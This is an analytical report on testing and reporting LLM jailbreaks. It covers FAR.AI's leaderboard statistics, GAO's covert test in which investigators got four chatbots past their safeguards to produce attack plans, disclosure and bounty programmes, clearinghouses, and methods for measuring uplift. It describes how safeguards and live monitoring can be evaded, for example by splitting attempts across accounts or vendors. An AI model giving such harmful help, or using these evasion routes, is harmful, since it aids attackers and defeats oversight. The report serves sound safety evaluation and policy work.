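The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking of the models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates an average cost by dividing the team's spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, the lowest of any field. A second calculation modelled an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success, with a correction for near-duplicates. It gives $206 for cyber, the highest of the four fields in which Grok failed. The order of the models was the same under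 both methods. All the figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The study also doesn't measure how the safeguards affect honest users. In the test without jailbreaks, Anthropic's systems blocked every request to Fable 5 before the model generated an answer. OpenAI's blocked fewer than 3% of the technical chemistry requests at that stage, but GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't comply with any of them. All these requests were harmful, so blocking them was correct, but a model that refused every request, harmless or not, would also get a perfect score. Fable 5's wide safety margin may have helped it here, and the study can't show how many harmless requests that margin also blocks.

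### What "none found" proves

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks, but other attacks might still work. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate of random attacks.

If a fraction *p* of all possible attacks are universal jailbreaks, a random attack has probability 1 − *p* of not being one, and the chance that *n* independent random attacks include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 attacks, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If *p* were any higher, finding no universal jailbreaks would have been less likely than that, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. Statisticians call the approximation 3/*n* for this bound the "rule of three".

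The rule requires a random sample, so it applies only to the first 1,000 attacks. A person chose the other 500, so they can't be used to lower the bound to 0.2%. But attacks from the same set as those 500 worked so often on Grok and Gemini that the failure of all 500 on the other two models may be stronger evidence than the results of the random attacks.

The pool contains more than 100 million possible attacks, so even a bound of 0.3% allows for 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The real number may be zero, but the random test alone cannot rule out that many.

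The evaluators' mistakes may also have led the team to overlook some attacks that work on most requests. When the team compared the evaluators' verdicts with human judgments on 600 responses, it found that they had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score the required 75%. In biology they missed a third, so at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% and fail. The miss rate can't really be that uniform, because the same evaluators recorded those ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But in practice an attack probably has to work on more than 75% of requests to pass.

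The bigger limitation is that the calculation assumes an attacker who learns nothing from failure. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds, such as UK AISI's automated method of February 2026. These cost much more to run, but they can be particularly effective against the strongest defences. An attacker using such a method can learn from each refusal what to try next, so the share of random attacks that work doesn't reliably predict how long it will take to find a successful one.

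The $14,200 figure has the same weakness. It is a lower bound on the average cost of a random search through this pool, assuming there is anything to find. A lucky attacker could spend less, and an attacker with a better method might not search the pool at all. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share this figure, but that does not show they are equally strong, since neither failed often enough to tell them apart.

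The study does very little to settle the June dispute. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, so the result applies to the repaired version. The study's first or second stage would also have eliminated any technique that unblocks only one kind of cybersecurity request, however well it worked on that kind.

### Covert testing

In covert testing, testers pose as ordinary customers and tell the developer only afterwards. This lets them learn how the developer would treat a stranger, which they can't do when they work with it openly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used covert testing in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan.

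For *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, GAO tested four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO reported that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO did not publish its prompts or reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

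The investigators needed one usable plan from each chatbot, whereas an attack in FAR.AI's study had to succeed on most requests in a field. They also checked the substance of the answers, which FAR.AI did not. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that they did research, carried out surveillance and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander who confirmed that the device would detonate.

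The plans still had faults. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a chatbot had overlooked and an attack date that did not match the intended event. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it did not test every instruction, and it did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

GAO's investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses and added material from outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk (2026). OpenAI complained that GAO did not always make clear which details came from ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with other sources, such as a web search.

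#### What four tests can show

GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. It tested each chatbot once, and the two scenarios may not have been equally difficult. One success in one attempt is consistent with any success rate from about 5% to 100%. The results therefore don't show how often another user would succeed, or whether Claude was safer than Grok.

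A single successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, although no number of failed attacks can prove that it can't. GAO's four tests are therefore good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards on all four platforms, but they are useless for ranking the platforms.

The companies could see a good record in the same exchanges. GAO official Kevin Walsh said one company had reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts. About a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and most of the rest to safer alternatives, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. That is less than 1%, but a low failure rate doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals and keep the few answers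 that help.

The test's results also go out of date quickly. GAO used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO did not test Fable 5. All four companies said they had improved their products since. OpenAI reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that the model refused the prompts behind the three faulty responses. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the check itself, and repeating old prompts tests only whether the old attack still works, whereas GAO's investigators would have changed their approach when the new model refused.

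### Monitoring live use

Every test depends on guesses about what attackers will do. Developers can also monitor real use, looking for requests that got past the safeguards and for accounts with repeated attempts. In an earlier GAO report, one developer said it collects information from users who break its rules and restricts their access. Monitoring succeeds if the developer notices a working jailbreak early enough to block it or stop the person using it.

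GAO's covert test was also a small test of monitoring, because the companies did not know the users were investigators. On all four platforms, the investigators got their information before anyone stopped them. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

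A developer also sees only its own traffic. An attacker who gets ten refusals from one company can take the request to another, and neither company will see the whole attempt. Someone who spreads the work over several accounts may be equally hard to notice. If a disguised request gets past a classifier and also fools the system that reviews the traffic later, the developer will record the exchange as harmless.

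A month with few detected jailbreaks is therefore hard to interpret. The developer doesn't know how many it missed, so the low count might mean strong safeguards or weak monitoring. Likewise, when Anthropic stated that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, it could speak only for jailbreaks that someone had reported or that it had noticed itself.

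## How discovered weaknesses are reported

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may need to tell the model's developer, other developers whose models have the same weakness, the government and eventually the public. AI companies have adopted only parts of the reporting routine that software security has used for decades, so what happens to a report depends heavily on whose model the researcher jailbroke.

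### Coordinated disclosure in software security

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately to the company that makes the program. The researcher then keeps quiet for a limited period, called an embargo, while the company fixes the flaw. Afterward, they publish the details so that users know to install the fix. The time limit stops the company from suppressing the report. Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, unless a patch comes out sooner or there is a compelling security reason to wait.

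A coordinator can help when a flaw affects several companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has played this role since 1988. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own programme, described in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The programme aims to have the agency, the company and the researcher publish at the same time.

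In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that AI companies should copy this system. Neither is neutral, since Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

### Where jailbreaks fit badly

The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards without users having to install anything. That makes repairs quicker, but it also removes the main reason for telling users about a flaw. Publishing the flaw still helps other developers, who may have the same problem, and anyone who wants to check that the company dealt with it.

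An embargo on publishing a weakness should end when the weakness is fixed, but a fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete, and attackers could use a published description of the technique to look for variations. Other companies may not have fixed the weakness at all, and downloaded copies of open-weight models stay vulnerable.

Evidence of a weakness can also stay dangerous after the developer fixes it. Code that exploits a software flaw stops working on a computer once its owner installs the fix, but instructions for a chemical weapon still work after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them. A researcher might be able to describe the jailbreak safely in general terms but still have to keep the prompts and answers secret for years.

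Researchers also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies' legal protections for security researchers may not apply, because many companies explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

### Telling the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest reporting channels. Both pay for some jailbreaks, but only from accepted applicants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. After the June order, Anthropic also opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies.

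| Channel | What it covers | Who can report | What the researcher may publish | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants under an NDA | No jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI's bounty | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants under an NDA | No prompts, answers or findings | Yes |
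| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, once the researcher and Anthropic have agreed on timing | None |

The cyber programme also lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic already treats ordinary software flaws similarly. In its HackerOne policy, it asks researchers to coordinate when they publish and leaves them free to report similar flaws elsewhere.

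Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure, since the government had just taken Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports them, as Anthropic announced the open programme on the day the controls ended. Biology arguably also warrants stricter treatment, because a leaked answer could remain useful to an attacker indefinitely, but this justifies keeping the answers secret more than it justifies banning any mention that a jailbreak existed.

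#### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's exclusion is partial, however. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. The programme sends reports about harmful content elsewhere.

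Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option lets the user explain the jailbreak or guarantees that anyone will act.

They also dispute that repairs take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, though the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Google may be right that a lasting solution takes years, but it would still need a better way than a thumbs-down button to learn about new jailbreaks in the meantime.

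SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. His email contained screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is one researcher's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But he had no way to find out whether the model was still dangerous, so he could not know whether to warn anyone else. A researcher who finds a software flaw can set a deadline and then publish, but publishing a working chemical weapons jailbreak might help someone use it.

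Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this fear explains SpaceXAI's silence.

In 2024 Anthropic invited anyone with a safety concern to write to a dedicated email address, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak to developers therefore goes a little too far. But an email address is a weak channel if nobody has promised to reply. Many researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues also didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

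### Why developers want secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that a jailbreak published before it is fixed gives every attacker a chance to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also keeps the test questions and classifier details confidential, which makes sense because both would help someone prepare an attack.

Secrecy with no end date is harder to defend. Since repairs are incomplete, developers have some reason to keep the exact prompts private after a fix. But that doesn't justify stopping a researcher from privately warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic can pass on the warning itself, because it reserves the right to share or publish whatever participants submit, but the researcher needs permission.

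Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. These terms would deal with most of the danger of publication, but companies would lose some control over their reputations, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the current agreements mainly protect.

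Strict terms may also put off the people developers want to attract. Commenters on the forum Hacker News mostly criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, and one with a close interest in the subject said it was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away.

### Developers grading their own flaws

The company that receives a report usually decides how serious it is. Anthropic grades bounty submissions using an internal rubric, at its "sole" discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to underrate the severity of findings, because they advertise how well their models withstand testing. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that developers dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

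Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer knowingly underrating a serious jailbreak. But bounty NDAs would stop participants from publishing one, so the lack of examples is little evidence either way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and it would be counted in published statistics.

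### Telling other developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models, but researchers usually have to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting forms that collect between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Most of the forms omit some of the details a developer needs to reproduce the problem, such as the model version and the product through which the researcher used it.

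Developers can also report weaknesses to each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. The members have since exchanged "jailbreak repositories", according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

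Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Their finding is compatible with sharing through the Forum, because its exchanges are confidential and outsiders would see little of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share every serious jailbreak or only a few old ones. Sharing is voluntary, and SpaceXAI isn't a member.

Competition law may also discourage companies from sharing. The Forum's director told a House subcommittee that firms needed clearer guidance on what they may exchange under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

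### Telling the government

Developers mostly brief the US government voluntarily. Meserole said many have their own channels to agencies, including CAISI, and urged Congress to strengthen those channels before creating new ones. He also wanted clarity about when the government might have to release information that companies had shared in confidence.

A week after he testified on June 4, officials learned of the Amazon finding through a phone call. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, and Anthropic already worked with CAISI, but neither connection ensured that officials received a shared technical assessment with the finding.

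Anthropic has since promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. However, Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to pass on.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would be a single place to report jailbreaks. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, an independent organisation would take reports all year, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish and would pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

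#### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, was released on July 1, 2026. It grew out of a proposal by 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A researcher answers at least six questions, and the tool produces a standard report and suggests who should receive it. It doesn't store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target for attackers.

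At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Specialists at CERT/CC review each report and contact the affected companies if they think it warrants action (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). FLARE-AI therefore lets people submit a jailbreak once and reach a coordinator, but it does not grade severity or pay researchers, and developers don't have to respond.

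#### Gold Eagle

The US government has created its own clearinghouse, but for flaws in software rather than weaknesses in AI safeguards. Section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", and the White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones that people find and help distribute patches, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. If someone jailbroke Fable 5 and used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, Gold Eagle would be the place to report the flaw, but its stated purpose doesn't cover the jailbreak.

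Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix anything, and at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon now manage it together. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and qualifying reports then open cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

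Gold Eagle might expand to cover jailbreaks. The legal definition of a vulnerability in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers any feature of software or of a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, and a weakness in a safety classifier arguably qualifies. FLARE-AI and Gold Eagle also feed into the same system, VINCE. For now, Anthropic's promise to take part in the government's clearinghouse does not give researchers a new place to report jailbreaks.

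### How the route shapes the evidence

An official deciding whether to restrict a model sees only the findings that reach the government, as they were reported. Bounty programs mostly find universal jailbreaks in biology, and the developer decides what officials learn about them. An executive can reach an official much faster by phone, but the official may hear that a jailbreak is alarming before anyone has checked what it does. In June, the joint review by Anthropic, Amazon and the government came after the order.

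When someone reports a weakness in a public post, anyone can see the claim, but few people can check it. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic dismissed Pliny the Liberator's claim about Fable 5 partly because the method left the separate classifiers working. Outsiders would need the full prompts to test that reply, and publishing them would be dangerous if Pliny was right.

The number of reported jailbreaks can be a misleading measure of a model's safeguards. A company with an open reporting programme will accumulate reports, while one that ignores them may appear to have no jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's comparison, the two models with universal jailbreaks came from Google and xAI, which exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. The comparison covered only four companies, too few to show that better reporting led to stronger safeguards, but an official who relied on the number of reports could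 easily restrict the wrong model.

How a jailbreak is reported can affect its severity rating. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique gets the top score for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidentiality reduces the immediate danger, but it can't stop an attacker from finding the same technique independently.

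## Checking what a reported weakness adds to an attacker's abilities

A jailbreak can work as reported and still give an attacker nothing new. The important measure is its capability gain, also called uplift, which is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools (the baseline) already allow. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 largely by claiming that the Amazon technique produced no capability gain, because other models could do the same things.

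Checking a claim like this takes five steps:

1. Confirm that the output came from the named model.
2. Reproduce it.
3. Measure how often the technique works.
4. Have an expert in the field judge the output.
5. Compare it with the baseline.

### Confirming that the jailbreak works

The first step is difficult for Fable 5 because Anthropic's system sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored about 93% when Opus 4.8 could retry the questions Fable 5 refused, and about 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied roughly two in five of the correct answers in the higher score. Someone who overlooks the fallback could also credit Fable 5 with a dangerous answer that Opus 4.8 wrote. The developer can check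 its logs to see which model answered, but an outsider needs a full record of the session.

Someone other than the finder should then repeat the attack in a new session on the same version of the model, because a model's answers vary and one good answer may be luck. That person needs the exact prompts and settings. After the GAO's covert test, Anthropic asked the agency for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results", in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

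The success rate affects how much work an attacker must do. A technique that works 5% of the time takes 20 tries on average to succeed. This is a small obstacle in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often run the model's code and discard the failures automatically. It is a bigger obstacle for someone trying to make a chemical weapon, who may have no safe or cheap way to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

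Testers who run thousands of attacks usually need software to decide which ones succeeded, and a single automated judge tends to report too many successes. Franco (2026), who ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, had a panel of three models judge every apparent success again and counted only those that a majority confirmed. If each judge independently mistook one failed attack in ten for a success, a majority would do so for about three in a hundred. Real judges often make the same mistakes as each other, so the improvement is probably smaller.

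Even a confirmed success may be useless to an attacker, so an expert has to look at it. The GAO, for example, took its bomb plans to a bomb squad commander. Testers can run a software exploit on an isolated computer to see if it works, so the expert's main job there is to judge how much of the work the model did.

In the Amazon case, it is unclear how much of the work the model did. Anthropic says the model produced exploit code in one instance, but Moussouris, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, describes test scripts that could become proof-of-concept code after several more stages. If skilled researchers did most of that remaining work, an attacker without their skills would get much less from the same jailbreak. A full transcript would let an expert separate the model's contribution from the researchers'.

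### A comparison with four arms

Measuring capability gain requires a controlled comparison, in which similar people attempt the same tasks in the same time with different tools. Each group is an "arm" of the experiment. Four arms are enough to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effects of the model and of everything else an attacker could use:

- Existing tools. In cybersecurity these include vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. For a bomb plot, the equivalent would be a web search.
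- Weaker public models. The testers should be free to jailbreak these too, since an attacker would.
- The jailbroken model, with its remaining safeguards switched on.
- The same model without safeguards. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 comes close to this.

Suppose that testers give each arm 100 programs, each containing one hidden flaw, and count how many flaws the people in that arm can find and exploit. Experts check the results without knowing which arm produced them. All the numbers here are invented:

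| Arm | Flaws found and exploited, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Existing tools | 10 |
| Weaker public models | 26 |
| Jailbroken model | 30 |
| Same model without safeguards | 80 |

The capability gain from the jailbreak is 4 points, the difference between the jailbroken model and the weaker public models. Comparing the jailbroken model only with existing tools would give a gain of 20 points, but attackers could already get 16 of those from the weaker models.

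The model without safeguards exploits 50 more flaws than the jailbroken one, so the safeguards still block most of what the model can do. If the jailbroken model had also scored 80, the jailbreak would have completely defeated the safeguards, at least for this kind of task. An attacker with such a jailbreak would score 54 points higher than with the weaker models.

A gain of 4 points could easily be due to chance. If the arms are treated as independent random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.26 × 0.74/100), or about 12 points. The true gain could be zero or as much as 16 points. With 1,000 programs in each arm, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

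The average can also hide the most important result, which is success on tasks that attackers couldn't otherwise do. Suppose nobody can exploit 10 of the 100 flaws with existing tools or weaker models. If the jailbroken model's four extra successes all came from those 10, the jailbreak would give attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. If they came from the 90 easier flaws, an attacker might do as well by spending a little longer with a weaker model. Testers should therefore report results for easy and difficult tasks separately.

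### Anthropic's replication of the Amazon finding

Anthropic compared Fable 5's output in the Amazon report with what other models could do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* named only GPT-5.5 among the models with the same level of capability, and said other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. On June 30, Anthropic gave a longer list:

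| Model | Named as able to find the same flaws | Able to produce the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic gave the first three models only as examples of those that could find the flaws, so "Not named" doesn't mean that a model failed. Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, which involved a single flaw. The list includes Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

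Opus 4.8 is especially relevant because it answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. If Opus 4.8 was able and willing to find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, blocking Fable 5 from doing so kept little from an attacker.

Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. The other models "could" produce the demonstration even if they succeeded only once in a hundred tries, while Fable 5 might have succeeded every time. It's also unclear whether the other models had to find the flaw themselves or Anthropic pointed them to it. Finding a flaw can be most of the work, so a model that has to be shown the flaw is much less useful to an attacker.

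#### Who else confirmed it

No independent replication of the comparison between models has been published. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the report, but it described the comparison as its own testing. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. That judgment is about how hard the safeguards are to break, so it doesn't establish whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws. In his statement on lifting the controls, as quoted by Paubox, Lutnick said Commerce and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and did not mention the comparison.

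Moussouris agrees with Anthropic and told TechCrunch that other models could find the bugs in the paper, according to Slashdot's *Cybersecurity Vets Protest 'Dangerous' US Government Ban On Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. She also told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), but she has not reported rerunning the test. The open letter Stamos organised also claimed that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the findings, but it included no test data.

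Their claims make Anthropic's result more plausible, since security professionals use these models every day and would probably notice if Fable 5's output were extraordinary. But the claims don't measure how large the gain was.

Amazon's paper may contain a better comparison. According to Luta Security, the researchers gave their code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, which correspond to three of the four arms. Moussouris has not said publicly how the three models compared. Those results could show how much of Mythos's ability the technique brought out of Fable 5.

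### Pliny the Liberator's screenshots

Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives from Fable 5, and posted screenshots on X. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and said the rest contained only general information that was already public.

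Pliny could have misattributed an answer by mistake. He described a method that used several AI agents together, so a different model may have written some of the text. The fallback to Opus 4.8 may also have misled him. SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic thought was responsible. Pliny also published what he said were Fable 5's internal instructions, but Anthropic has not confirmed that they are genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

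Anthropic is well placed to identify the source of an answer because it has the logs. But it is also the company with the most to lose if the jailbreak is real, and nobody outside it can check the logs. An independent tester could settle the question if Pliny shared the full sessions and Anthropic shared the matching records.

Anthropic's separate argument about public information is weaker. A novice can take weeks to find the right facts, reject the wrong ones and put them in order, even if every fact in an answer is available online. A model that does this in minutes has provided a capability gain. To rule that out, Anthropic would need to compare people using the answers with people using a search engine, and it has not published such a test. The screenshots don't show a gain either, so the dispute provides very little evidence for or against Fable 5's safeguards.

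### The missing control in the GAO test

The investigators in the GAO's covert test knew which chatbots they were using and had experts check the plans, but they had no control group. Anthropic objected that the GAO could not measure uplift without one, according to FedScoop. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation, IBTimes UK reports.

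The GAO could show without a control that people could get past the safeguards and obtain information that could help in an attack, but it needs one to claim that the chatbots made the planning easier. Kevin Walsh of the GAO told Cybernews that AI was "making it easier for us to do terrible things to each other", and Cybernews added that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. That may well be true, but the test didn't measure how long the same investigators would have taken without a chatbot.

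A fair test would randomly assign people with similar experience to use either a jailbroken chatbot or a web search, and give both groups the same 12 hours. The experts would then grade the plans without knowing how each group had made them. Random assignment matters because, as the GAO noted, the time needed could vary with the user's experience. It would also help with OpenAI's complaint about which details came from ChatGPT. If the groups were equally skilled, the difference between their plans would be a reasonable estimate of what the chatbot added.

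The search group might produce equally good plans, which would make Anthropic's objection decisive. Or the chatbots might save so much time that the GAO's finding would prove stronger than it looked without a control.

### "Other models can do it too"

Anthropic's argument about the Amazon finding is that taking Fable 5 offline doesn't stop an attacker from getting the output if another model can produce the same thing.

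The argument works for one isolated output if the attacker can get that output elsewhere about as easily and reliably. The exploit demonstration seems to meet that condition if Anthropic's replication is right. Kimi K2.7, which SC Media describes as an open-source Chinese model, is on the list, and the US government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

In June, people on both sides used this argument but compared different things, so both could be right. The administration official who told Axios that no other model surpassed Mythos was comparing the model without safeguards to its competitors, which corresponds to the 54-point gap in the invented example. Anthropic was comparing the jailbroken Fable 5 to weaker models, which corresponds to the 4-point gap.

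According to CyberScoop, the open letter's third claim was that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, even a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would add little to an attacker's abilities. But Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model. An official who believes this has good reason to worry about a more serious jailbreak, even if the one Amazon found was minor.

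#### The baseline keeps rising

When developers measure a jailbreak against whatever else is available to attackers, each release of a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the measured capability gain from jailbreaking every other model. Suppose each new model lets attackers complete five more tasks out of 100 than the one before, and each developer compares its jailbreaks only with the previous model. Every jailbreak would seem to add little, but after ten releases attackers could complete 50 more tasks.

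Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks uses a baseline that changes over time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would add nothing to an attacker's abilities because every scanner detects the flaw.

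In this example the baseline rose for a reassuring reason, since defenders can also use a Log4Shell scanner to find what to fix. A competitor's poorly safeguarded model would also raise the baseline and lower the measured gain, even though it might help attackers much more than defenders.

Still, attackers do have access to the competitor's model. An official who ignored that might withdraw Fable 5, deprive defenders of a useful tool and leave attackers no worse off. The current baseline is therefore the right one for estimating what withdrawing a single model would achieve today. To see how much attackers have gained overall, testers could also compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date. If a weaker model does provide the same dangerous help, that is a reason to look at its safeguards too.

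#### One demonstration may understate the technique

Some of the flaws in the Amazon test were already public, so every model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Anthropic also said that the flaws it saw in a demonstration of the technique all appeared relatively simple. Both points support Anthropic's view that the output was harmless, but they make the comparison less informative. A task that even small models can handle doesn't show whether Fable 5 would do better on a harder one.

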